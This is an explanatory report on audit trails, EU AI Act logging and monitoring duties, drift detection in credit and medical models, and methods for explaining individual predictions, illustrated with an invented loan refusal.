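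In one scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The customer complains months later, when the facts are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails. With an audit trail, investigators could look up the version, instructions and settings in force on the day of the advice, and who had approved them. The trail would show the order of events but, as the researchers acknowledge, not whether one caused another, so investigators would still have to interview staff and analyse the conversation to understand why the chatbot gave that advice.

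Ojewale and colleagues also released an open-source tool, llm-audit-trail, as a proof of concept. It attaches to common software for training and serving models, and a separate command lets compliance staff record approvals without touching the code. The tool writes each event as a line in a file and chains the lines with SHA-256, starting from the value "GENESIS". A checking function replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. For live requests, the tool stores hashes of the question and answer, with an optional short preview, instead of the full text. An investigator can therefore confirm that a saved conversation is genuine but cannot recover one that nobody saved. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research how auditors would use such a trail and whether it changes anyone's behavior.

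### When an entry is safely stored

A computer usually holds a new entry in temporary memory before moving it to permanent storage. If the lender's server returns the refusal and then loses power before the entry is moved, the refusal stands but its record is lost. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no design removes this delay, so a system must either answer before the record is safe or wait until it is.

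Beshane built a prototype that issues a signed receipt for every decision, stating whether the record had reached permanent storage when the system replied. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Someone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of continuing with a gap in the numbering.

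On an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel workers, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it did not wait for storage, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 240 a second, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding workers did not help, because entries have to join the log one at a time. Even the slower rate comes to more than 20 million requests a day, so a lender that decides 5,000 applications a day has no good reason to skip the wait, though a busy online service might.

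These figures come from one machine and one simple text-matching rule, with no AI model running. Beshane is also unusually frank that the released prototype did not reproduce the performance figures published for an earlier version of the system. The new version does not prove that a model ran correctly, and an operator who controls the keys could still show different histories to different people unless those people compare what they see or use an outside witness.

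The prototype also groups records into sealed batches using a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Changing any record changes that last hash. The lender can prove that one record belongs to a batch of 100,000 by revealing only that record and 17 hashes, because halving 100,000 about 17 times leaves one. A regulator could therefore check the refused applicant's entry without seeing anyone else's.

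### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor how the deployer uses it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not require a credit model to log the score, the threshold or the officer's name.

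The Act also leaves open how to protect the logs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), whose author is building a log-signing tool, points out that Article 12 prescribes no format and never mentions tamper-proofing. A log that the lender could have edited is weak support for the lender's own version of events, but the article goes too far in arguing that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them undetected, since courts and regulators often rely on ordinary business records.

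Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page limits the deployer's duty to automatically generated logs "under their control", and allows other laws, especially data protection law, to set a different period. As with the technical file, financial institutions keep the logs with their other regulatory records. The duty to keep logs does not cover an explanation that a loan officer types into a separate case file, because the AI system did not generate it.

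Six months is a short time to keep lending logs. The provider of model 3.2 counts a loan as repaid only after 24 months without a serious delay in payment. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would lose the record of most decisions long before learning how the loans turned out. An applicant who discovered a mistake in their credit file after eight months would also find the record of the decision gone.

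### The standards still in preparation

Two technical standards should fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. If the EU recognises a European standard by citing it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

Neither standard was final when Smith (2026) reviewed them in June 2026 in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard had reached its final draft, which the German standards body DIN also lists on its project page *Artificial intelligence*. The European one, *AI trustworthiness framework*, had just gone out for comment among members of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The standards seller iTeh lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, which would leave providers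 about six months before the rules apply.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, routine operation, automated checks and human interventions should all trigger logging, but the log contents it lists mainly concern faults (error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps). The refused loan would produce none of these, because the software worked as designed. The draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a particular one, so the provider would still decide how much to record about an ordinary refusal.

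The European draft is more useful on some points. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a provider could have its system log that a required human review never took place. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its source, which could mean well over six months. But the draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify that the approved version of a system was running, and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition and still be of little help to an applicant who wants to know what happened in their own case.

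Outsiders have limited influence over these choices and must buy the draft to read all of it. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the European Commission for more openness about how standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Changing models, varying outputs and long tasks

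The lender's scoring model runs on the lender's own servers and does the same arithmetic every time, so rerunning version 3.2 on the saved inputs should return 0.38 again. If it does not, part of the record must be wrong. The agent that checks payslips is harder to audit because it relies on a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers.

A hosted model can change without any action by the lender. Providers often offer a name that always points to the newest version, so a log containing only that name does not identify which version answered. The lender should request a fixed version where available and log the exact identifier returned with each answer. Even this may not be enough, since the provider can alter the filters or hidden instructions around the model without changing its identifier. Once the provider retires a version, the lender can no longer rerun it.

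Rerunning a language model may give a different answer even if nothing has changed. These models usually choose each word partly at random, and a different choice early on can lead to a different conclusion. Turning off the random choice reduces the variation but may not remove it, because computers round numbers as they calculate and hosted systems do not always add them in the same order. Suppose the agent recommends refusal in 70% of runs on the same file, and did so in June. A single rerun in December has a 30% chance of producing the opposite recommendation. Many reruns can estimate how likely each answer was, but they cannot establish which one the agent gave in June. The lender therefore has to store the original answer, along with the model's settings and the agent's full input.

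Long tasks can produce audit trails too large for a person to read. An agent that takes 240 steps on each of 500 applications a day produces 120,000 entries, and a person who read one every five seconds would need 167 hours to get through them. Ojewale and colleagues note that organisations will need tools to filter and summarise trails of this size. But the entries must first contain enough information to connect one step with another.

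Suppose the agent reads three payslips and misreads one at step 31, recording a monthly income of £2,100 instead of £2,700. At step 118 it uses that figure to calculate the debt ratio, and at step 239 it drafts the refusal. An investigator working backwards from the letter needs to know which payslip the calculation used. Time stamps alone cannot show this, because the agent read all three payslips before the calculation. If every entry lists the task number and the numbers of the earlier entries whose results it used, the investigator can go from step 239 to 118 to 31 without reading the rest. Each entry should also contain the exact request the agent sent to a tool and the exact reply, since the agent's summary of a payslip would repeat the mistake.

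The trail must also distinguish the agent from the employee it acts for. If the agent logs in with the employee's password, every action will appear to be the employee's. Help Net Security recommends signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold and storing the receipts where the agent cannot reach them, so that a faulty or hijacked agent cannot alter or delete the record of its actions.

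### Evidence that the lender does not hold

The evidence about an agent's decision is usually split between several companies. For a loan decision, the lender has the credit file, the threshold and the officer's review. The firm that built the agent has its instructions and test results. The company that runs the language model knows which version of the model answered and what else changed that week. When the lender's log ends with "request sent, answer received", the duty to keep logs under its control does not give the lender access to the other companies' records.

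In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the EU AI Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for the provider of a hiring system built on someone else's language model. Many of the answers depend on information that only the model's developer has. The Act entitles regulators to detailed documentation about the model. The firm building on the model must show that the finished system complies, but it is entitled to only a subset of that documentation, subject to trade-secret protection.

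The Act addresses this mainly through a written agreement between the two firms covering information, technical access and other help. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. A small firm may struggle to negotiate its own terms with a large developer. At a minimum, the lender should ask its supplier to agree to give notice of version changes, keep logs for as long as the lender does, and produce the relevant entries when an applicant complains.

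Companies can also link their logs without sharing them. Under a scheme that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the model's developer would give the lender a signed reference to the developer's log entry, with the version number and a hash. The lender would store this with its record of the refusal. If a regulator later obtains the developer's entry, it can check the entry against the hash. A match proves that nobody has changed the entry since June, but the scheme gives the regulator no way to make the developer hand it over.

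### Objections to detailed records

A complete audit trail is also a collection of sensitive data. The lender's would hold a second copy of applicants' debts and payslips, which thieves could steal. Ojewale and colleagues advise storing as little personal text as possible and keeping the full documents elsewhere under tighter control. Replacing the data with hashes is not enough. Beshane warns that hashing does not hide information that is easy to guess. Anyone who wants to know how many payments the applicant missed can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches. Adding a long, secret random number to the data before hashing prevents this.

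The same method eases the conflict with deletion rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but deleting an entry would break the chain. If the chain contains only hashes, the lender can delete the applicant's documents and the secret random number without breaking it, although nobody can then reconstruct the decision. The GDPR makes exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim, so the lender may be entitled to refuse a request while a dispute is possible, but it should not treat this as permission to keep everything forever.

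Staff have their own reasons to object. A log that times the officer's reviews can show that nobody is reading the files, but a manager can also use it to rank officers by speed. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resisted record-keeping required by accountability rules. Ojewale and colleagues argue that organisations should not use audit logs as an excuse to monitor workers, and should record every access to the logs. The lender could put this into practice by letting only the audit team see individual timings and by agreeing with staff on what the team may use them for.

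Records can also change the work they describe. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture", extending Philip Agre's 1990s theory of how organisations reshape work so that computers can track it. Someone decides which parts of an activity count, and people then adapt to what the system records. If the lender decides that a proper review takes at least 60 seconds, officers may leave the screen open for a minute and click "confirm" as before. If the system requires a written reason, they may paste the same sentence each time. The log will look better, and a supervisor who relies on it will pay less attention to anything it leaves out, such as whether the officer ever phoned an applicant to check a doubtful payment.

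To address this, the lender would do better to check the trail against evidence outside it than to keep fewer records, which would leave it knowing even less about how its officers work. Each month, a senior officer could take 20 refusals, decide them afresh from the original documents without seeing the score, and then talk to the officers who handled them. If the officers keep mentioning facts that the log has no field for, the lender needs to change what it records.

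## Detecting and recording drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. It can make a model less accurate even when the software hasn't changed, and no single log entry will look wrong. A complete audit trail can prove that model 3.2 ran as approved on the day of the refusal, but the model was trained on loans made between 2020 and 2022, and borrowers and the economy may have changed since then.

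### Kinds of drift

Let x stand for the facts about a borrower and y for the outcome, repaid or not. P(x) describes how common each combination of facts is, and P(y) how common each outcome is. P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome for a borrower with a given combination of facts.

Covariate drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs. It can happen because different people borrow. If a lender starts advertising on a price-comparison website, its new customers may have higher debts than its old ones. The inputs can also change while the people stay the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new credit company that checks everyone's file for marketing purposes, leaving an enquiry on each one. A model that treats recent enquiries as a warning sign will then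 rate people as riskier, although their risk has not changed.

P(y) changes when an outcome becomes more or less common. Suppose a recession raises the share of borrowers who fail to repay from 10% to 15%, while those who fail still resemble those who failed before. The overall odds of repayment drop from 9:1 to about 5.7:1, or 0.63 times their earlier value. An applicant who used to have an even chance of repaying now has odds of 0.63:1, or a 39% chance. With a threshold of 0.50, the lender now approves riskier borrowers than it intended.

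In real concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same facts lead to a different outcome. If rents rise sharply, a borrower with the same income and debt ratio has less money left each month and is more likely to miss payments. A model with no feature for rent gives that borrower the same score as before.

These kinds overlap because P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over all borrowers, so it cannot change unless P(x) or P(y|x) does. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts them by how well an organisation can detect them before the outcomes arrive: a change in P(x) is visible, a change in P(y) is partly visible, and a change in P(y|x) is invisible.

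A provider can also change the model. The data may be unchanged, so this is not drift in the strict sense, but as with drift, the lender will see decisions shift although it has altered nothing. For hosted language models, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes such as further training, storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money, substituting a smaller model trained to imitate the original, and editing the hidden instructions.

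### The population stability index

Lenders usually measure changes in their inputs with the population stability index. They divide a feature into bands and compare the share of people in each band at training (e, for expected) with the share now (a, for actual):

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 50% of the borrowers in the training data had a low debt ratio, 30% a medium one and 20% a high one. Among recently approved borrowers, the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

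| Debt ratio | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.0839 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. The terms a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so no band can contribute a negative amount, and a rise in one band never cancels a fall in another. The training data contain only approved borrowers, so they have to be compared with newly approved borrowers. Comparing them with all new applicants would produce a difference on the first day, even if nothing had drifted.

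By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Some firms set their alarm level at 0.2 instead. At 0.14, the lender would normally check where the new borrowers came from.

These cut-offs are only conventions, because the index also depends on the number of people and bands. With ten equal bands, chance alone would typically give an index of about 0.09 for 100 recent borrowers and about 0.0009 for 10,000. If a band is empty in one of the two periods, the index becomes infinite. The cut-offs also do not measure harm, because the formula does not consider whether the model's predictions are right.

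du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain to non-specialists, the overlap between the two distributions. It adds up the smaller share in each band, here 35% + 30% + 20% = 85%. The remaining 15% is the share of borrowers who would have to change bands to restore the old mix.

### A significance test and a running total of errors

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is used to check whether two distributions differ by more than chance would explain, by comparing their running totals. At training, 50% of borrowers were in the low band and 80% in the low or middle band. The figures are now 35% and 65%, so the largest gap is 15 percentage points. If nothing had really changed, a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time in a sample of 20 recent borrowers, but practically never in a sample of 2,000.

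Large samples cause the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects stability because chance would produce such a gap only 0.15% of the time, though few lenders would care about half a percentage point.

Other methods track errors instead of inputs. One is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions that researchers have also used it to follow the performance of medical AI. Suppose the lender expects 10% of loans to fail and tolerates one extra percentage point. Each month it subtracts 11 from the percentage of loans that failed and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 5. With failure rates of 10%, 12%, 13%, 12% and 13%, the total goes 0, 1, 3, 4, 6.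 The alarm comes in the fifth month, although the failure rate was never more than three points above the expected 10%.

### Why a change in inputs is a poor guide to accuracy

Suppose that in the training data, 96% of borrowers with a low debt ratio repaid, compared with 90% of those with a medium ratio and 75% of those with a high ratio, and that the model predicts exactly these rates. The table compares two later situations.

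| Situation | Share of borrowers (low/middle/high) | Share who repay in each band | Overall repayment | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 50/30/20% | 96/90/75% | 90% | n/a |
| Only P(x) changes | 35/30/35% | 96/90/75% | 87% | 0.14 |
| Only P(y\|x) changes | 50/30/20% | 96/90/60% | 87% | 0 |

Overall repayment falls by about three points in both situations. When only the mix of borrowers changes, the index rises to 0.14, but the model's predictions remain correct for every band. When borrowers with high debts become less likely to repay, the index stays at zero even though the model overstates their chance of repayment by 15 points.

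Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran this comparison on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by the American online lender Lending Club. The experiment added artificial drift and tracked four measures computed from the inputs and scores. When only the relation between facts and outcomes changed, none of the four changed at all, because none of them uses outcomes. The experiment doesn't show how often such pure concept drift occurs in real lending, where the causes of default often leave some trace in the inputs too. This kind of drift is a particular worry in fraud detection, because fraudsters imitate honest customers.

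Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, deliberately triggered false alarms in a drift test. They took two public models that classify chest X-rays and altered the internal numbers computed from each image in a way that mathematically could not affect the results. A drift test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none. Neither model reached the researchers' own minimum for accuracy. This matters little here because they were testing what an alarm means, not whether the models were accurate enough for clinical use.

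The lender should therefore monitor its scores as well as its inputs. Monitoring scores alone can miss drift, since two features can move in opposite directions and leave the average score unchanged.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Lenders can check a model directly by comparing its predictions with what happened, but in consumer credit the outcomes usually take 12 to 36 months to arrive, according to Solozobov. Under model 3.2's 24-month rule, a loan from June 2025 has no final outcome until June 2027 unless it fails sooner. Because only failures are settled early, a lender that looked only at settled loans after six months would find that every one had failed. It can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age, such as the share of June 2025 loans in arrears after six months with the share of June 2024 loans in arrears at the same point.

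Some software estimates a model's accuracy before the outcomes are known. If 1,000 borrowers have an average predicted chance of repayment of 90%, the software calculates that 900 will repay. This estimate is reliable only while the predictions match real repayment rates, and concept drift breaks that match. In the last row of the table, the software would still forecast 90%.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid its loan, and even those who borrow elsewhere do so on different terms. Drift can therefore make the lender's refusals less accurate while its repayment figures improve. If unpaid phone bills start to count as missed payments, the model will reject some people who would have repaid. The borrowers it still approves may repay more reliably than before, and the lender could mistake this for a sign that the model has become more accurate.

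The random approvals suggested earlier would fill part of this gap. If 12,000 people a year score below the threshold and the lender approves one in 50 of them, it makes 240 loans. That is enough to estimate a repayment rate of around 60% to within about six percentage points, but too few for a useful estimate for a small group such as applicants under 25. Hospitals face the same gap if AI reports apparently normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays. A radiologist can check the AI's report the same day, whereas the lender has to risk money and wait two years to learn whether a loan is repaid.

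### Evidence from hospitals

Much of the best field evidence on drift comes from medicine, where outcomes often arrive within days or weeks. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The study tracked discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk, measured here as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

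One system predicted which patients would need intensive care within 24 hours. In its first six months of use, its discrimination (how well it ranked patients by risk) barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The figures later fell to 0.78 and 0.71. A hospital that checked only discrimination would have noticed the problem late. This matters when decisions depend on a fixed threshold, because a model can still rank patients well when the threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of risk. Calibration did not decline first in every system. In one that used scans, discrimination fell more, from 0.86 to 0.79.

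In all four systems, missing inputs were more strongly associated with poor calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. Often a laboratory result was still pending when the model ran. The study covers one organisation and cannot prove that missing inputs caused the decline, but counting them takes little effort and doesn't require outcome data. The lender could count how often the credit bureau's reply fails to arrive in time.

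It is hard to guess which changes will affect a model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, the drift detector did not flag the change. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. The detector flagged both changes, and the model's discrimination for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

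In a simulation on past data, the Toronto team also found that retraining after a drift alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The size of the benefit is doubtful, because they report a gain in discrimination of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which would mean that the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Detectors also need a lot of data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Their detector registered the change in the data caused by the pandemic, with a delay, while the classifier's average ability to distinguish positive from negative cases stayed stable. When they artificially increased the proportion of male patients, samples of 500 images never triggered the detector,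 and samples of 4,000 triggered it only when the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 images, and a small lender would have the same difficulty gathering enough cases.

Articles on drift often quote Vela and colleagues' finding that 91% of models degrade over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the figure refers to 128 combinations of models and datasets in one study, so it is not the share of deployed systems that will degrade.

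### Repeated tests of hosted language models

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often hosted language models, like the one behind the lender's payslip agent, seem to change without notice. They tested 189 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each test sent the letter "x" and requested one piece of text in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely replies. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average over 24 tests with the average over the next 24 and counted only very large jumps.

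The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed because anyone can download their internal numbers. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices the researchers used, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities.

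Controlled trials support the general approach. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), researchers altered a model they hosted while a separate program tested it hourly. The program detected each change on its next test, except for a small reduction in the randomness setting, which took 18 tests.

A detected change may not matter for the user's task. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between its measures of change and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. But large deviations coincided with lower pass rates on long computer tasks, perhaps because small errors accumulate over many steps. That is a reason for concern about an agent that takes 240 steps per application. The lender could keep 100 invented applications with known correct answers, run the whole agent on them every week and count the mistakes.

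### What to record

When a drift alarm goes off, the record should let someone judge later whether the lender responded sensibly. An entry for the rise in debt ratios might read as follows (all of it invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Borrowers in the January 2025 dataset: 50/30/20% |
| Threshold | Investigate at 0.10, suspend automatic scoring at 0.25; set on 14 March 2025 |
| Alarm | 1 October 2025: index 0.14, from 4,000 borrowers approved in September |
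| Cause | New customers from a price-comparison website; no increase in missing fields |
| Decision | Keep model 3.2; check early arrears monthly; head of credit risk, 6 October 2025 |
| Retraining | None |

The lender should set the threshold before any alarm, when nobody has a reason to raise the threshold. It should also keep the training data as the baseline. If the low band lost one percentage point to the high band every month for 15 months, the index would reach 0.14 when measured against the training data, but would never exceed 0.001 when measured against the previous month.

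Retraining should wait until someone has found the cause of the drift. If a credit bureau's data feed is broken, a model trained on the new data will learn the fault. Whoever retrains the model should update its documentation and keep a way to return to the old version.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lives. The Act calls this post-market monitoring, and its aim is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. This year's amendments require the Commission to publish guidance instead, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline*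 (2026) from the privacy think tank FPF. For credit scoring, the monitoring duty begins with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

The article does not specify an index, a threshold or a frequency, or how to monitor a model whose outcomes are known only after two years. This duty falls on the provider, although the lender holds the repayment data. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the lender, to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but the two firms would benefit from agreeing in their contract on which outcomes the lender will send and how often.

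The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a procedure for changing an AI device after drift is detected. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe in advance the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make each listed change without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that some changes still need a new application.

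The maker of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original accuracy targets on patients whose data had not been used in training, and the team compared its subgroup results with the old version's. These plans were still uncommon in 2024, before the final guidance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised that year had one.

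A credit-model provider could adopt the idea. Its plan might allow retraining on newer loans every six months, prohibit new features, and block any version that rejects more than 30% of applicants under 25 who would have repaid. The AI Act gives some providers a reason to write such a plan. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider specified them in the original assessment and the technical documentation.

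## Explaining a single prediction, and why the explanations can mislead

When the loan officer confirmed the refusal, the screen displayed two reasons, the high debt ratio and the missed payments. These came from separate software, because Model 3.2's 400 decision trees produce only a score and the lender needs another program to work out which facts lowered it to 0.38. That program produces a post-hoc explanation, which is an explanation made after the fact for a model too complex to read. Many such explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit or blame for a prediction. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the model's output.

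The three methods below all rely on changing the application and seeing what happens to the score. Suppose the applicant is typical in every respect except debt and missed payments, and the software swaps one or both of these facts for those of average applicants:

| Debt ratio | Payment record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.60 |
| The applicant's | Average | 0.50 |
| Average | The applicant's | 0.55 |
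| The applicant's | The applicant's | 0.38 |

The debt alone lowers the score by 0.10 and the missed payments alone lower it by 0.05, but together they lower it by 0.22. The extra 0.07 arises only when both are present, and an attribution method has to divide it between them somehow.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply around one case. LIME works as follows:

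1. Create many variations of the case by changing some of its facts.
2. Run the black box on each variation and note the score.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the scores, matching them most closely where the weights are high.
5. Present the numbers in that sum as the explanation.

For the refused loan, suppose the original application has a weight of 1, each version with one fact changed has a weight of 1/2, and the version with both changed has a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting sum starts at 0.631 and subtracts 0.147 for the debt and 0.097 for the missed payments. If the weights fall faster, to 1/10 and 1/100, the amounts subtracted become 0.164 and 0.114. The user has to choose how quickly the weights fall, and nothing in the model determines the right choice.

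A real model has too many features for LIME to try every combination, so LIME draws a random sample. With 5,000 variations, it took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Another sample may give a somewhat different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook LIME's sources of uncertainty.

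To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models simple enough that they already knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those features. The result is encouraging, but nobody can run the same check on a true black box. If a model is strongly nonlinear even for inputs close to the case being explained, no simple sum will describe its behavior well.

### Shapley values

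The sum in the first LIME example gives the applicant a score of about 0.388, slightly more than the real 0.38. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method whose attributions always add up exactly to the model's score. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

The calculation starts from a baseline, here the average applicant's 0.60, and adds the applicant's facts one at a time. Because the effect of each fact depends on which came first, the method averages over every possible order:

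| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first (0.60 → 0.50 → 0.38) | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Missed payments first (0.60 → 0.55 → 0.38) | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Average | −0.135 | −0.085 |

The two averages add up to −0.22, the whole distance from 0.60 to 0.38. Debt is the main reason for the low score.

For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

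S is any set of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in it. f(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With ten features the formula requires 1,024 scores, and with 30 it requires more than a billion. SHAP therefore usually relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

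Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction. A feature that is absent from the case gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution does not fall. A LIME-style fit produces the same values only with the particular weights that Lundberg and Lee derived. These weights make the sum exact for both the applicant and the baseline, and set how much each combination in between counts.

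This result leaves the choice of baseline open, so it does not show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, as is sometimes assumed. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with typical approved applicants, who in this invented case have cleaner payment records than applicants in general but somewhat larger debts, since people with good records find it easier to borrow. Their score is 0.70. Replacing only their debt with the applicant's lowers it to 0.60, replacing only their missed payments lowers it to 0.50, and replacing both lowers it to 0.38.

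| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first (0.70 → 0.60 → 0.38) | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Missed payments first (0.70 → 0.50 → 0.38) | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Average | −0.11 | −0.21 |

The main reason for the refusal is now the missed payments, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored lower than the average applicant, and the second explains why they scored lower than people who got the loan. The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. A lender legally required to give its main reasons could pick the baseline that produces the more convenient reason, so it should choose the baseline in advance and log it with every explanation.

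SHAP software also commonly assumes that features are independent. It may therefore run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The training data contains no such people, so the model's scores for them mean little, but the software still includes those scores in the average.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The person does not need to understand the model to use this explanation. Wachter and colleagues intended such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

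To find a counterfactual, software looks for an altered application x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the score of the altered application, y is the target score (0.50 for the loan), and d(x, x′) measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

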